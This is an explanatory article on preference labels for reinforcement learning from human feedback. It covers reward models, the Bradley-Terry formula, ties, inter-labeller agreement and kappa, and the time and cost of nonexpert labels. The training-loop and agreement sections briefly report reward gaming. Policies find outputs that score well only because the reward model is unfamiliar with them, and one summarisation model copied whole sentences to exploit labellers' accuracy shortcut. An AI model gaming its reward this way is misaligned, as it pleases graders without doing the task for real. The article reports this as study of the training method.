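# Preference labels from nonexpert workers: reliability, time and cost, and training on feedback that arrives late

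## What is a preference label, and how does it train a model?

A preference label is a recorded judgement that one of two or more outputs is the best, or that they are equally good. The outputs might be two short clips of a simulated robot trying to run, or two chatbot answers to the same question. Developers collect thousands of these labels to train AI systems towards goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as writing a fair summary or doing a clean backflip. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

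In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system called the policy chooses actions or writes text, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts itself to earn more. Games provide a reward automatically, but most tasks don't, and a policy needs far more attempts than any person could grade. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose between clips of Atari games or simulated robots, then learned the reward from their choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text using GPT-2, an early language model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the method, known as RLHF, with enabling the success of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of three kinds of training that usually follow a language model's initial training on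 raw text. The other two are imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

Nonexperts have done much of the judging. These labellers have no special training in the task's subject or in the learning system. Some are crowd workers, whom developers recruit through an open online platform and pay by the task. Others are contractors, whom developers hire and brief for a project. How useful their labels are, and how much harm a late or careless label does, depends on how developers use them.

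### The training loop

In outline the loop has four steps:

1. The policy produces outputs, such as stretches of play or answers to a prompt.
2. A person looks at two of them and picks the better one.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a second neural network that gives any output a score, so that its scores match the choices as closely as possible.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher on the reward model.

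Then the loop repeats, because a policy that has changed produces outputs unlike the ones people judged. (Christiano and colleagues ran acting, labelling and fitting side by side, without waiting for one to finish before starting the next.)

A reward model lets a few thousand human labels guide a much larger amount of training. In the Atari experiments, people gave 5,500 labels per game while the policy trained for 50 million timesteps, or about 9,000 timesteps per label. Each label covered two clips of 25 timesteps, so the labellers saw at most 275,000 timesteps, just over half of one per cent of the total. The reward model supplied the policy's reward on every timestep, including those nobody watched. Once it has learned from a few hundred choices that shooting an enemy ship is good, it can apply that to every ship the policy shoots. The text experiments also used few labels relative to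 the amount of training. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human comparisons to train a model towards a chosen style over 2 million practice continuations of book excerpts, and people then preferred its writing to the original model's 86% of the time.

The price of this leverage is that the policy trains on a guess. It can find outputs that score well only because the reward model has never met anything like them. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original language model:

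$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for text $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a text ten times as likely as it was under the original model, that text loses about $2.3\beta$ from its score. The policy can still change, but only where the reward model's score rises enough to offset the penalty.

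### Why comparisons and not scores

Asking workers for a score out of 100 seems better than asking them to compare two options, because a comparison gives only one bit of information and you can work out the comparisons from the scores.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that reasoning on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They ran seven experiments with 100 people each, randomly assigned each person to give numbers or compare pairs, and then converted the numbers into comparisons. For distances between cities, the converted numbers put the pair in the wrong order 46% of the time, against 17% for direct comparisons. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 18% and 6%. Advertising taglines have no right answer, so the experiment measured disagreement instead, and the rates were almost the same,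 at 31% and 29%. Direct comparisons did better in all seven tasks. People evidently don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Direct comparison also avoids the problem that different people can use different numbers to express the same judgment.

Shah and colleagues also show mathematically that comparisons give better final estimates only on tasks where their error is low enough to offset the smaller amount of information each one provides. They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

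Results from reward learning also favor comparisons over numerical scores, except on Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful as such numbers in synthetic tests. Christiano and colleagues fitted some reward models to exact scores taken from the task itself. On simulated robots, this worked much worse than fitting to comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. Human inconsistency can't explain the difference, since no human supplied the scores. On Atari, where the rewards were clipped to a narrow range, neither method was consistently better.

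### Four sources of labels

The loop works the same way no matter who or what makes the choice. Nonexperts can do it, as the contractors did in the 2017 experiments. They were given a one- or two-sentence description of each task and, for Atari, were asked to play the game for five minutes first.

Experts also provide preference labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of just over 40,000 compared pairs of chatbot answers. Labellers needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions, and work experience in software engineering to judge code. The requirements for general questions were lower.

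A scripted label comes from a program that knows the true reward and picks whichever output earned more. Such labels are instant and free, and researchers use them to compare training methods under controlled conditions. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a set of test tasks in which the script can flip 10% of its answers, skip pairs, or give extra weight to the end of a clip, to imitate human failings one at a time. But a script needs a reward that someone has already written down, and people turn to preference labels when they don't have one.

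The fourth source is a language model that receives both outputs, often with a written principle to apply, and returns a choice. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have less noise and more bias. If that is right, averaging over more labels helps human labels more than model labels, because it reduces noise but not shared bias. Models now do much of the labeling, but people still do some of it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the workers it engages through data work platforms.

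### From choices to a reward

To fit a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a labeller picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers A is 50%. That chance rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher, 88% if it scores 2 points higher, and 95% if it scores 3 points higher. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players to predict how often the stronger one wins. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a raw score of 7 is meaningless without another score to compare it with.

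For text, the reward model usually gives one score to the whole answer. For clips, Christiano and colleagues' model scored each timestep and added up the scores. A label doesn't show which moment made a clip better, so the network has to learn that from many clips. When labellers choose among four outputs, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the bottom of the fraction has four terms.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the labels:

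$$L = -\left[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\right]$$

The pair $(\mu_A, \mu_B)$ is the label, (1, 0) if the person chose A and (0, 1) if the person chose B. Suppose the reward model puts A ahead by 1. If the labeller also picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller picks B, it is 1.31. The push on the score difference equals the gap between the prediction and the label, 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a surprising label moves the reward model nearly three times as hard as an expected one. That is how the model learns from its errors, and it is also why a wrong label on an easy pair does so much damage. (Developers can soften the effect with noise-tolerant losses.)

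*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main assumptions the formula makes about people: their preferences never run in a circle, a single number captures those preferences, only the difference between scores matters, and it doesn't matter which labeller saw which pair. Real labellers often violate these assumptions. People still use the model because it is simple and its predictions are usually close enough to train on.

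### "Equal" and "cannot tell"

Some pairs have no winner. The 2017 interface gave contractors two extra buttons for this, and the recording scheme has become standard in robotics work:

| Answer | Recorded label (A, B) | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | (1, 0) | Raises A's score relative to B's |
| B is better | (0, 1) | Raises B's score relative to A's |
| Equal | (0.5, 0.5) | Pulls the two scores together |
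| Cannot tell | None; the pair drops out | None |

"Tie" and "can't tell" carry different information. In a task about balancing a pendulum, two fallen pendulums counted as a tie, and the reward model should learn that they are equally bad. A pendulum off the edge of the screen counted as "can't tell", which gives the model nothing to learn.

Preference datasets for language models often don't let labellers choose a tie. Wang and colleagues offered six grades, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, plus the option "neither response is valid". They discarded a pair if even one labeller chose that option. For each remaining pair, they averaged three labels and rounded the result. If it was zero, they kept the pair in the published data but didn't train reward models on it.

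*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) shows how forcing a choice can distort a reward model. If people see some pairs as tied and pick at random when forced to choose, a reward model fitted to their choices will keep the outputs in order but understate every difference between them. For example, if evenly matched outputs tie a third of the time, a true difference of 1 comes out as about 0.90. Recording ties as (0.5, 0.5) shrinks the differences by the same amount on average, because random picking also gives each tied output half the wins in the long run. Liu and colleagues instead add the tie to the formula as a third outcome with its own probability. This did better in their training experiments, although language models, not people, had labelled the ties.

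It is less clear how much the handling of ties matters in practice. Using scripted labels on a maze and two puzzle games, *RENEW* (2026) compared leaving ties out with recording them as 0.5 and found small differences, with neither method consistently better. But on *B-Pref*'s hardest walking task, Lee and colleagues got better results from scripts that could declare ties or skip pairs than from a script that always picked a winner. Ties probably matter little when they are rare, but they stop being rare when the two outputs come from systems of nearly equal quality, which is where *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found them concentrated.

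### Agreement, and what it leaves out

With no answer key for most preference questions, the usual check on labels is whether a second labeller makes the same choice. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two labellers, or a labeller and a reference answer, choose the same option. It flatters everyone, since two people clicking at random between two options agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

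$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With two equally popular options, chance agreement is 50%, so 75% observed agreement gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. With four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, and the same observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.67. If there are two options and both labellers pick the left-hand output 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.22.

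Published kappas depend partly on how the labels were cleaned. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3, using a variant of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Wang and colleagues give 0.878 on the same measure for HelpSteer2-Preference and 0.890 for their own data. Those two figures were calculated after cleaning, which kept the three labels per pair that agreed best and removed pairs where even those three were far apart, so they reflect the filtering as much as the labellers.

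High agreement between labellers doesn't make their labels right either. A label only compares answers, and as Lambert points out, the chosen answer may be the less wrong of two wrong ones. Labellers can also share a mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards a false answer for sounding confident, and two labellers with that habit would agree. Labellers may have shared a mistake when Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise articles. Some seem to have checked accuracy by looking for sentences copied from the original, which is quick and usually works. The model learned to copy whole sentences, and labellers preferred its summaries to the ones people had written.

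## How long does a judgement take, and what does it cost?

The main cost of a human preference label is paying for the labeller's time. Choosing between two clips of a simulated robot takes about four seconds, but choosing between two finished pieces of professional work can take more than an hour, so labels have no standard price.

### Clips and images

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors clips one to two seconds long, and the average answer took 3–5 seconds. A whole task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For an Atari game, they estimated five hours of work for 5,000 labels, which comes to about $36 at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, or 0.7 cents a label. Renting the computer for a day of training cost about $25. They argued that there was little left to gain from methods that need even fewer labels, because the two costs were already so close.

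Crowd workers can be just as fast. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) asked 109 nonexperts in 13 countries which of two situations was closer to a robot's goal. Their system, HuGE, uses the answers to decide where the robot should explore next. They suggested that each person give 30 labels, which took less than two minutes on average. At that speed, all 2,678 labels they collected amount to less than three hours of work. Several of the same researchers then built GEAR, a system that lets a robot practise without anyone resetting it. In their paper on GEAR, *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) put the time for 12 similar questions at about two minutes, or 10 seconds each.

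Longer clips give the reward model more to learn from in each label, but they take longer to judge. Christiano and colleagues tried different lengths and found that people needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip. A clip of a second or two therefore took hardly longer to judge than a single frame and was much more useful. Once a clip was long enough to follow, judging time grew roughly in proportion to its length, and longer clips were still more helpful per label but less helpful per frame. They chose the shortest clips for which judging time was already roughly proportional to length. Some earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many labels as that work, with less than ten times as much human time.

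Some video comparisons take longer. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) paid people on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, £2.50 to judge 22 pairs of videos of computer-generated gestures. Average pay was £7.23 an hour, so the average session lasted almost 21 minutes, or 57 seconds per pair. That includes time spent on the closing questions, which per-click timing would leave out.

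The evidence is mixed on whether comparing is quicker than scoring. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds to rate how well a caption fitted an image, and comparisons were not significantly faster. Much of the time went on reading the captions, which both tasks require. In *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a dataset about emotion in images and other media, one comparison cost about 60% as much as one full rating session, because people didn't have to keep a scale in their heads. The project needed slightly more comparisons than it would have needed rating sessions, so the total came to 64% of the cost of rating. The saving probably depends on how much of the work is deciding and how much is taking in the material.

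### Text, code and professional work

Reading the text soon takes up most of a labeller's time. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 evaluators as they each judged 100 items from each dataset of chatbot conversations. A judgement took 56–57 seconds on average, excluding pauses longer than 30 seconds.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that cleaned up public preference data to train reward models, reports that each pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes to judge and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the work. They could use search engines and language models to check facts, and for many pairs with a factual answer, a language model had already checked the responses, which made labelling much faster. The team produced 2,000–3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which suggests a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, costing between $8,000 and $80,000.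 Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so the true cost of the labour may be higher.

Long answers take even longer to judge. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave people a deliberately hard question, a source document and two long answers based on it. Picking the better answer took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, even after the researchers removed unusually long times. At that pace, the 5,000 labels that took five hours for an Atari game would take 582 hours.

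In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) studied agent transcripts, the step-by-step records of a language model using tools to carry out a task. They hired three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, to check errors that a language model had already flagged. This took about 20 minutes per transcript for customer service and 30 minutes for data-science code. These times are for checking one transcript for errors, and anyone choosing between two transcripts would have to read both.

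Finding the errors unaided takes longer. Pisupati and colleagues cite a figure of about two hours per transcript for SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. The figure comes from an earlier dataset called TRAIL. According to *MAADBench* (2026), a test of tools that spot faults in groups of AI agents, one person spent 40 minutes on each SWE-bench transcript in TRAIL and four others spent 20 minutes each checking it, so the two hours are the combined time of five people.

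The slowest comparisons here come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on real office work. Professionals compared documents, spreadsheets and other work products from their own occupation, without knowing who or what had made them, and wrote detailed reasons for their judgements. Reviewing a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, which the researchers valued at $86 using median US wages. Each model went through nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. At more than an hour each, that is about 2,000 hours of professional time per model. Training on such judgements would also require paying professionals to review the work.

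To separate the effect of time from the effect of wages, the table prices each job at the same $15 an hour:

| What the person does | Source | Time | Cost at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two short robot or game clips | Christiano and colleagues | 3–5 seconds | 1–2 cents |
| Rates an image caption | *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* | About 10 seconds | 4 cents |
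| Judges a chatbot response | *PERSONAJUDGE* | 56–57 seconds | 24 cents |
| Compares two long answers about a document | CH-Wang and colleagues | 7 minutes | $1.75 |
| Checks flagged errors in an agent transcript | Pisupati and colleagues | 20–30 minutes | $5.00–7.50 |
| Reviews professional work for the first time | Patwardhan and colleagues | 109 minutes | $27.25 |

The time per judgement grows more than a thousandfold from top to bottom, while the highest hourly rate discussed below is only about seven times the lowest. A developer who wants cheaper labels will therefore usually save more by giving people less to read than by finding people who work for less.

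(These times come from different kinds of clock. Some leave out pauses and some cover the whole session, so small differences between them mean little.)

### Getting more out of the same reading

Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four texts instead of the better of two, so that the effort of reading the prompt would go further. A little arithmetic shows how much this can save. Suppose the prompt is $p$ words long and each answer is $q$ words long. A choice between two answers requires reading $p + 2q$ words and gives at most one bit of information. A choice among four requires $p + 4q$ words and gives at most two bits. The reading per bit is then

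$$\text{two answers: } p + 2q \qquad\qquad \text{four answers: } \frac{p + 4q}{2} = \frac{p}{2} + 2q$$

Compared with a two-way choice, a four-way choice halves the amount of prompt text a worker reads per bit of information and leaves the amount of answer text unchanged. In the summarisation experiments, the article could run to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each summary to 75. At those lengths, the reading per bit falls from 650 tokens to 400. The saving is much smaller in the style experiments, where the prompt was a book excerpt of only 32 to 64 tokens and each continuation had up to 24. For a 48-token excerpt with 24-token continuations, the reading per bit falls from 96 tokens to 72.

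That is the best case, because choosing among four texts is harder than choosing between two, and the extra thinking takes time that a word count doesn't include. The label also doesn't record how the three losing texts compare with each other.

CH-Wang and colleagues asked people to mark the passages they liked and disliked in both answers, tick reasons for each, and then choose the better answer. This took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than choosing alone, probably because people had to read closely and weigh these points anyway. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite gave a before-and-after pair for training. Including these, an average session produced 10.4 pairs instead of one, or one every 44 seconds. The model calls cost almost nothing compared with the labour.

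The researchers warn that more pairs don't automatically mean more learning, but human judges did prefer the model trained on rewrites. It scored 1634 on a chess-style rating scale, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary preference labels. When the researchers cut the number of rewrite pairs to match the number of ordinary ones, the score was still 1620, so the kind of pair seems to have mattered more than the quantity. The test was small, with one 8-billion-parameter model and 40 prompts.

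Asking for reasons can add more time than this. The *PERSONAJUDGE* evaluators explained their judgements aloud afterwards, which added 4.6 to 5.1 minutes per item to a judgement that had taken less than a minute. Part of the difference is probably timing, since CH-Wang and colleagues' labellers marked passages while the text was fresh, whereas the *PERSONAJUDGE* evaluators had to work through the conversation a second time.

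### The cost of a usable label

A wage and a time per answer give the cost of an answer, and not every answer becomes a usable label. Some go to gold questions, which have known answers and are there to test the labeller. Developers throw some of the others away, and they may want several people to label the same item. Putting these together gives

$$c = \frac{w\,t\,k}{(1-g)\,a}$$

where

- $c$ is the cost of one labelled item
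- $w$ is the hourly pay
- $t$ is the time per answer, in hours
- $k$ is the redundancy, or the number of different people who label each item
- $g$ is the share of questions that are gold questions
- $a$ is the share of answers to the real questions that developers can use.

Platform fees and any paid training come on top.

In GEAR's simulated task, a simple agent learned to move between rooms. Balsells and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $0.50 for 12 questions, or 4.2 cents per answer. Four of the 12 were gold questions on a separate control task, which raised the cost of each of the eight real answers to 6.25 cents.

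The researchers discarded the work of 12 of the 78 participants, who did too badly on the gold questions. The other 66 were asked 528 real questions in total and produced 445 usable labels. The missing 83 were presumably "I don't know" answers. A usable label cost about twice as much as an answer: 7.4 cents if only the accepted workers received their $0.50 ($33 in total), or 8.8 cents if all 78 did ($39).

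A GEAR label cost 8.8 cents, 12 times Christiano and colleagues' estimate for Atari. This is because the hourly rate was about 2.1 times as high, each answer took about 2.8 times as long, and gold questions and discarded answers, which the 2017 estimate leaves out, raised the cost by another factor of 2.1. GEAR's task needed less than a tenth as many labels as an Atari game, so the total bill was about the same.

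Much of the testing cost comes from keeping each worker only briefly. If every GEAR worker had answered 96 real questions after the same four gold ones, each real question would have cost 4.3 cents instead of 6.25. Ziegler and colleagues saw the same effect. To find good workers, they paid for test questions and for bad work they never used, which could easily cost more than the labels themselves in a short training run. This extra cost was modest in their longer runs, and developers can spread it over several projects by keeping the workers who do well.

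Rejected work can also be a minor expense. In *E³mo-Bench*, 383 of 400 carefully rated samples passed a consistency check, so $a$ was 0.9575. At that rate, the project would have had to start with about 2,236 samples to end up with 2,141 good ones, an increase of 4.4%. Redundancy would have cost far more, because the method called for 15 people to rate each sample, or 33,540 rating sessions in total.

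Having several people judge the same item doesn't always multiply the cost by the number of people, because checking an answer is often quicker than producing one. Averaged over its two kinds of task, the TRAIL process described in *MAADBench* took 35 minutes for the first reader and 20 minutes for each of the four checkers. At an assumed $20 an hour, the checkers raise the cost of a transcript from about $12 to $38, roughly three times as much for five times as many people. Another way to save money is to get multiple answers for only some questions. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five people each and the rest to one, an average of 1.2 answers per question. How many answers to buy depends on how unreliable each one is.

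### Who earns what

Several of the costs above are estimates, calculated by multiplying a measured time by an assumed wage, rather than records of what the workers were paid. Christiano and colleagues used the minimum wage, *MAADBench* used $20 an hour, and Patwardhan and colleagues used official median wages for each occupation, which average about $47 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues say their figure is probably too low for people with so much experience.

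Some projects state what they paid. *TRACER* (2026), a project on simulating chatbot users, paid ten trained annotators 50 RMB (about $7) an hour. They had at least an associate degree and about a year's experience of labelling data for AI. *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well AI systems find relevant text and images in specialist subjects, paid annotators a base rate of $7 an hour, adjusted by about 10% for quality, to work on questions in the subject of their degree. The paper describes this as competitive with what teaching assistants earned at the annotators' universities.

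So subject knowledge doesn't necessarily cost more than routine labelling. A student with the right degree can earn the same as a general annotator elsewhere, and experienced US professionals cost several times as much as either. Pay seems to depend at least as much on where people live and what other work they could get as on what they know.

Crowd workers usually receive a fixed sum per job, so their hourly rate depends on how long the job takes them. GEAR's $0.50 comes to $15 an hour only if the job takes two minutes. A worker who spends another minute finding the job and reading the instructions earns $10 an hour, and one who spends two extra minutes earns $7.50. A requester can also reject the work and pay nothing. *To Rate or Not To Rate* paid the participants who completed its study successfully, so workers who failed the attention checks risked not being paid.

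Training has the same effect on short jobs. The Atari contractors played for five minutes before they began, about as long as 80 labels took, which is trivial next to 5,000. The same five minutes would have more than tripled the length of the job for a GEAR worker with two minutes of questions. Either the developer pays for that time, which makes the labels much more expensive, or the worker trains unpaid. This is one reason short crowd jobs come with a few lines of instructions, while the *Counsel* data scientists read detailed guidelines, practised on sample transcripts and discussed their disagreements before they began.

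Waiting is a bigger problem with real robots, which produce new behaviour slowly. In one of Torne and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm learned to pick up and place an object over 20 hours, using about 130 labels. At four seconds each, that's less than nine minutes of judging, so someone hired to sit beside the robot for the whole run would have spent more than 99% of the time waiting. If the developer pays for the waiting at $15 an hour, each label costs $2.31. If people work remotely and are paid only for their answers, each label costs less than two cents, but any time they spend waiting for questions is unpaid.

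### Working against the clock

Hurrying people can lower both the price and the quality of their labels, but it is hard to say by how much. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, wanted labels quickly enough to use while the policy was still training, so Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, changed its usual quality checks to provide a very fast turnaround. The researchers found quality difficult to maintain over long periods. By the time the checks had identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels could already have been used to train the reward model.

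This doesn't show that the deadline caused the poor labels. Ziegler and colleagues used the same fast turnaround even for experiments that collected all their labels before training, so they had no slower group for comparison. The tasks were also ambiguous, and people disagree about ambiguous tasks even when they take their time. Still, the researchers planned to allow more time in future and to collect labels in batches, which would let them check each batch before training on it.

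*MRMR* advised annotators from the start to do no more than ten questions a day, to reduce pressure. At 10 minutes a question, that is 100 minutes of work a day, and an annotator's usual share of about 50 questions would take at least five days. The limit doesn't add to the wage bill, because the total hours are the same, but the labels take more days to collect. This delay matters little for a fixed dataset and a great deal when a policy is changing while its labels are being collected.

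## How often do nonexperts agree with one another and with the researchers?

When two people compare the same two pieces of AI-written text, they typically pick the same one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. The rate depends on who the labellers are, how many options they have, how alike the options are, and whether anyone has told them what "better" means.

### Agreement on language tasks

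Ziegler and colleagues checked their labels afterwards by having two of the authors answer 100 questions that labellers had already answered. Each question had four options, so random picking would produce 25% agreement. The two authors chose the same option 62% of the time when looking for the happiest continuation of a story, and 61% when looking for the best summary of a Reddit post. Two labellers agreed only 38% and 46% of the time, and an author and a labeller 44% and 38%. (The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labellers. The appendix, which has the full breakdown and the margins of error, gives those figures for pairs of labellers, and is probably right.)

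*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a more careful effort on a similar task, in which labellers chose between two summaries instead of four. The researchers paid labellers for their training, told them on some comparisons which summary the researchers had picked and why, answered questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These rates have margins of error of two and four points respectively, so they don't clearly differ. Across the training data, two labellers agreed 72% of the time.

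In 2022 OpenAI used about 40 contractors to label answers for InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. It chose them partly for how well they agreed with the researchers on a screening test. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. So screening for agreement with the researchers didn't produce a group that agreed more among themselves.

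For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic recruited crowd workers, judged them by how well they wrote rather than by their labels, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. On about 320 comparisons, researchers and crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time. The researchers suspected that this was a poor sample, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 workers from Prolific judge pairs from the same dataset, and their choices agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time.

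The table puts these results on one scale. The last column is Cohen's kappa, calculated on the assumption that all options were equally popular.

| Task | Who is compared | Options | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiest continuation, 2019 | Two labellers | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Author and labeller | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| | Two authors | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Best summary, 2019 | Two labellers | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
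| | Author and labeller | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Two authors | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Better summary, 2020 | Two labellers | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| | Researcher and labeller | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT answers, 2022 | Two screened labellers | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two unscreened labellers | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic chat replies, 2022 | Researcher and crowd worker | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
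| The same dataset, 2026 | New crowd worker and existing label | 2 | 56.1% | 0.12 |

Workers can disagree as much when they score responses as when they choose between them. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers rated 900 chatbot responses. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Two individual workers would probably have agreed less, because an average varies less than one person's scores.

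Training may explain some of the gap between 77% agreement in the 2020 summaries and 63% in Anthropic's conversations, but we can't tell how much from these figures. Judging a short summary of one post is a narrower job than judging a conversation about any topic, and neither project randomly assigned people to receive training.

### What the percentages hide

After correcting for chance, the 2019 authors' agreement rate of about 60% is slightly better than the InstructGPT contractors' 72.6%, with a kappa of 0.47 against 0.45. The correction also makes some gaps look wider. On a two-way choice, an increase in agreement from 63% to 77% roughly doubles the kappa, from 0.26 to 0.54.

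Kappa doesn't correct for how hard the pairs are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same policy, and about 80% when one came from a model and the other from a person. Those rates give kappas of about 0.30 and 0.60, even though the people and their standards were the same. Training relies heavily on the harder same-policy pairs, because developers usually improve a policy by comparing two of its own outputs.

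Leaving out undecided answers raises agreement too. The 77% and 73% for the 2020 summaries exclude any comparison where either person was indifferent. If people agreed half the time on a fifth of all pairs, because they had no real preference, and 77% of the time on the rest, the overall rate would be about 72%. Anthropic dropped every comparison on which the crowd worker chose the weakest available preference, so its 63% would probably have been lower if it had kept them.

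A low agreement rate can also make individual labellers look worse than they are. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each of two labellers finds it with probability $q$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

At 72.6% agreement, $q$, the chance that a labeller is right, is 84%. If the two labellers tend to make the same mistakes, the true figure is lower. On the 2019 summaries, labellers agreed with one another more than with the researchers. The labellers' shortcut of looking for copied sentences might explain the difference, but the margin of error is five points, so it could be due to chance.

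### Why people disagree

The formula assumes that there is a right answer and that people sometimes miss it, which explains only some disagreements. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes of disagreement by whether they come from the data, the task or the labeller. It also separates systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation.

Random slips account for some of the disagreement between the workers and the researchers. The largest reward model that Anthropic's researchers trained on the crowd workers' labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. You would expect this if many of the workers' errors were random, because a model fitted to tens of thousands of labels can average some of them out.

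Other disagreements arise because people interpret the question differently. Researchers in the 2020 summarization study agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can reveal a mistake or settle what counts as a good summary, but it can also lead one person to give in. Crowd workers rarely get to discuss their comparisons. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that vague instructions may partly explain low agreement. When instructions ask only for answers that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", a labeller can't tell whether to apply the company's policy, the community's standards or a personal view.

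Even a clear question can require awkward trade-offs. Ziegler and colleagues found that their labellers often had to choose among summaries that each had a different flaw, such as a factual error, a missing point or a repetition. They suggested asking people to describe a problem with a summary instead. Two people who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that both are real.

People also disagree because their tastes differ, and more careful labelling wouldn't remove these disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* examined 100 disagreements from each of two preference datasets and found that people often wanted different lengths and formats, or reacted differently to creative writing. They also disagreed about when a chatbot should refuse a request and which of two refusals was better.

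Values also matter, but they are hard to predict from a person's background. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 Prolific workers score the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100. People who had seen more toxic behaviour online gave higher scores on average, while more educated, male or liberal people gave lower ones. The workers' measured traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while the content of the requests explained 27%.

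Some people may have no preference until someone asks for one. Wu tested how firmly workers held their choices by secretly swapping some of the replies they had chosen. After picking the better of two chatbot replies, each worker explained the choice on a new page. For four of the 20 pairs, that page showed the rejected reply as if the worker had chosen it. Workers failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the reply they had just turned down. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps.

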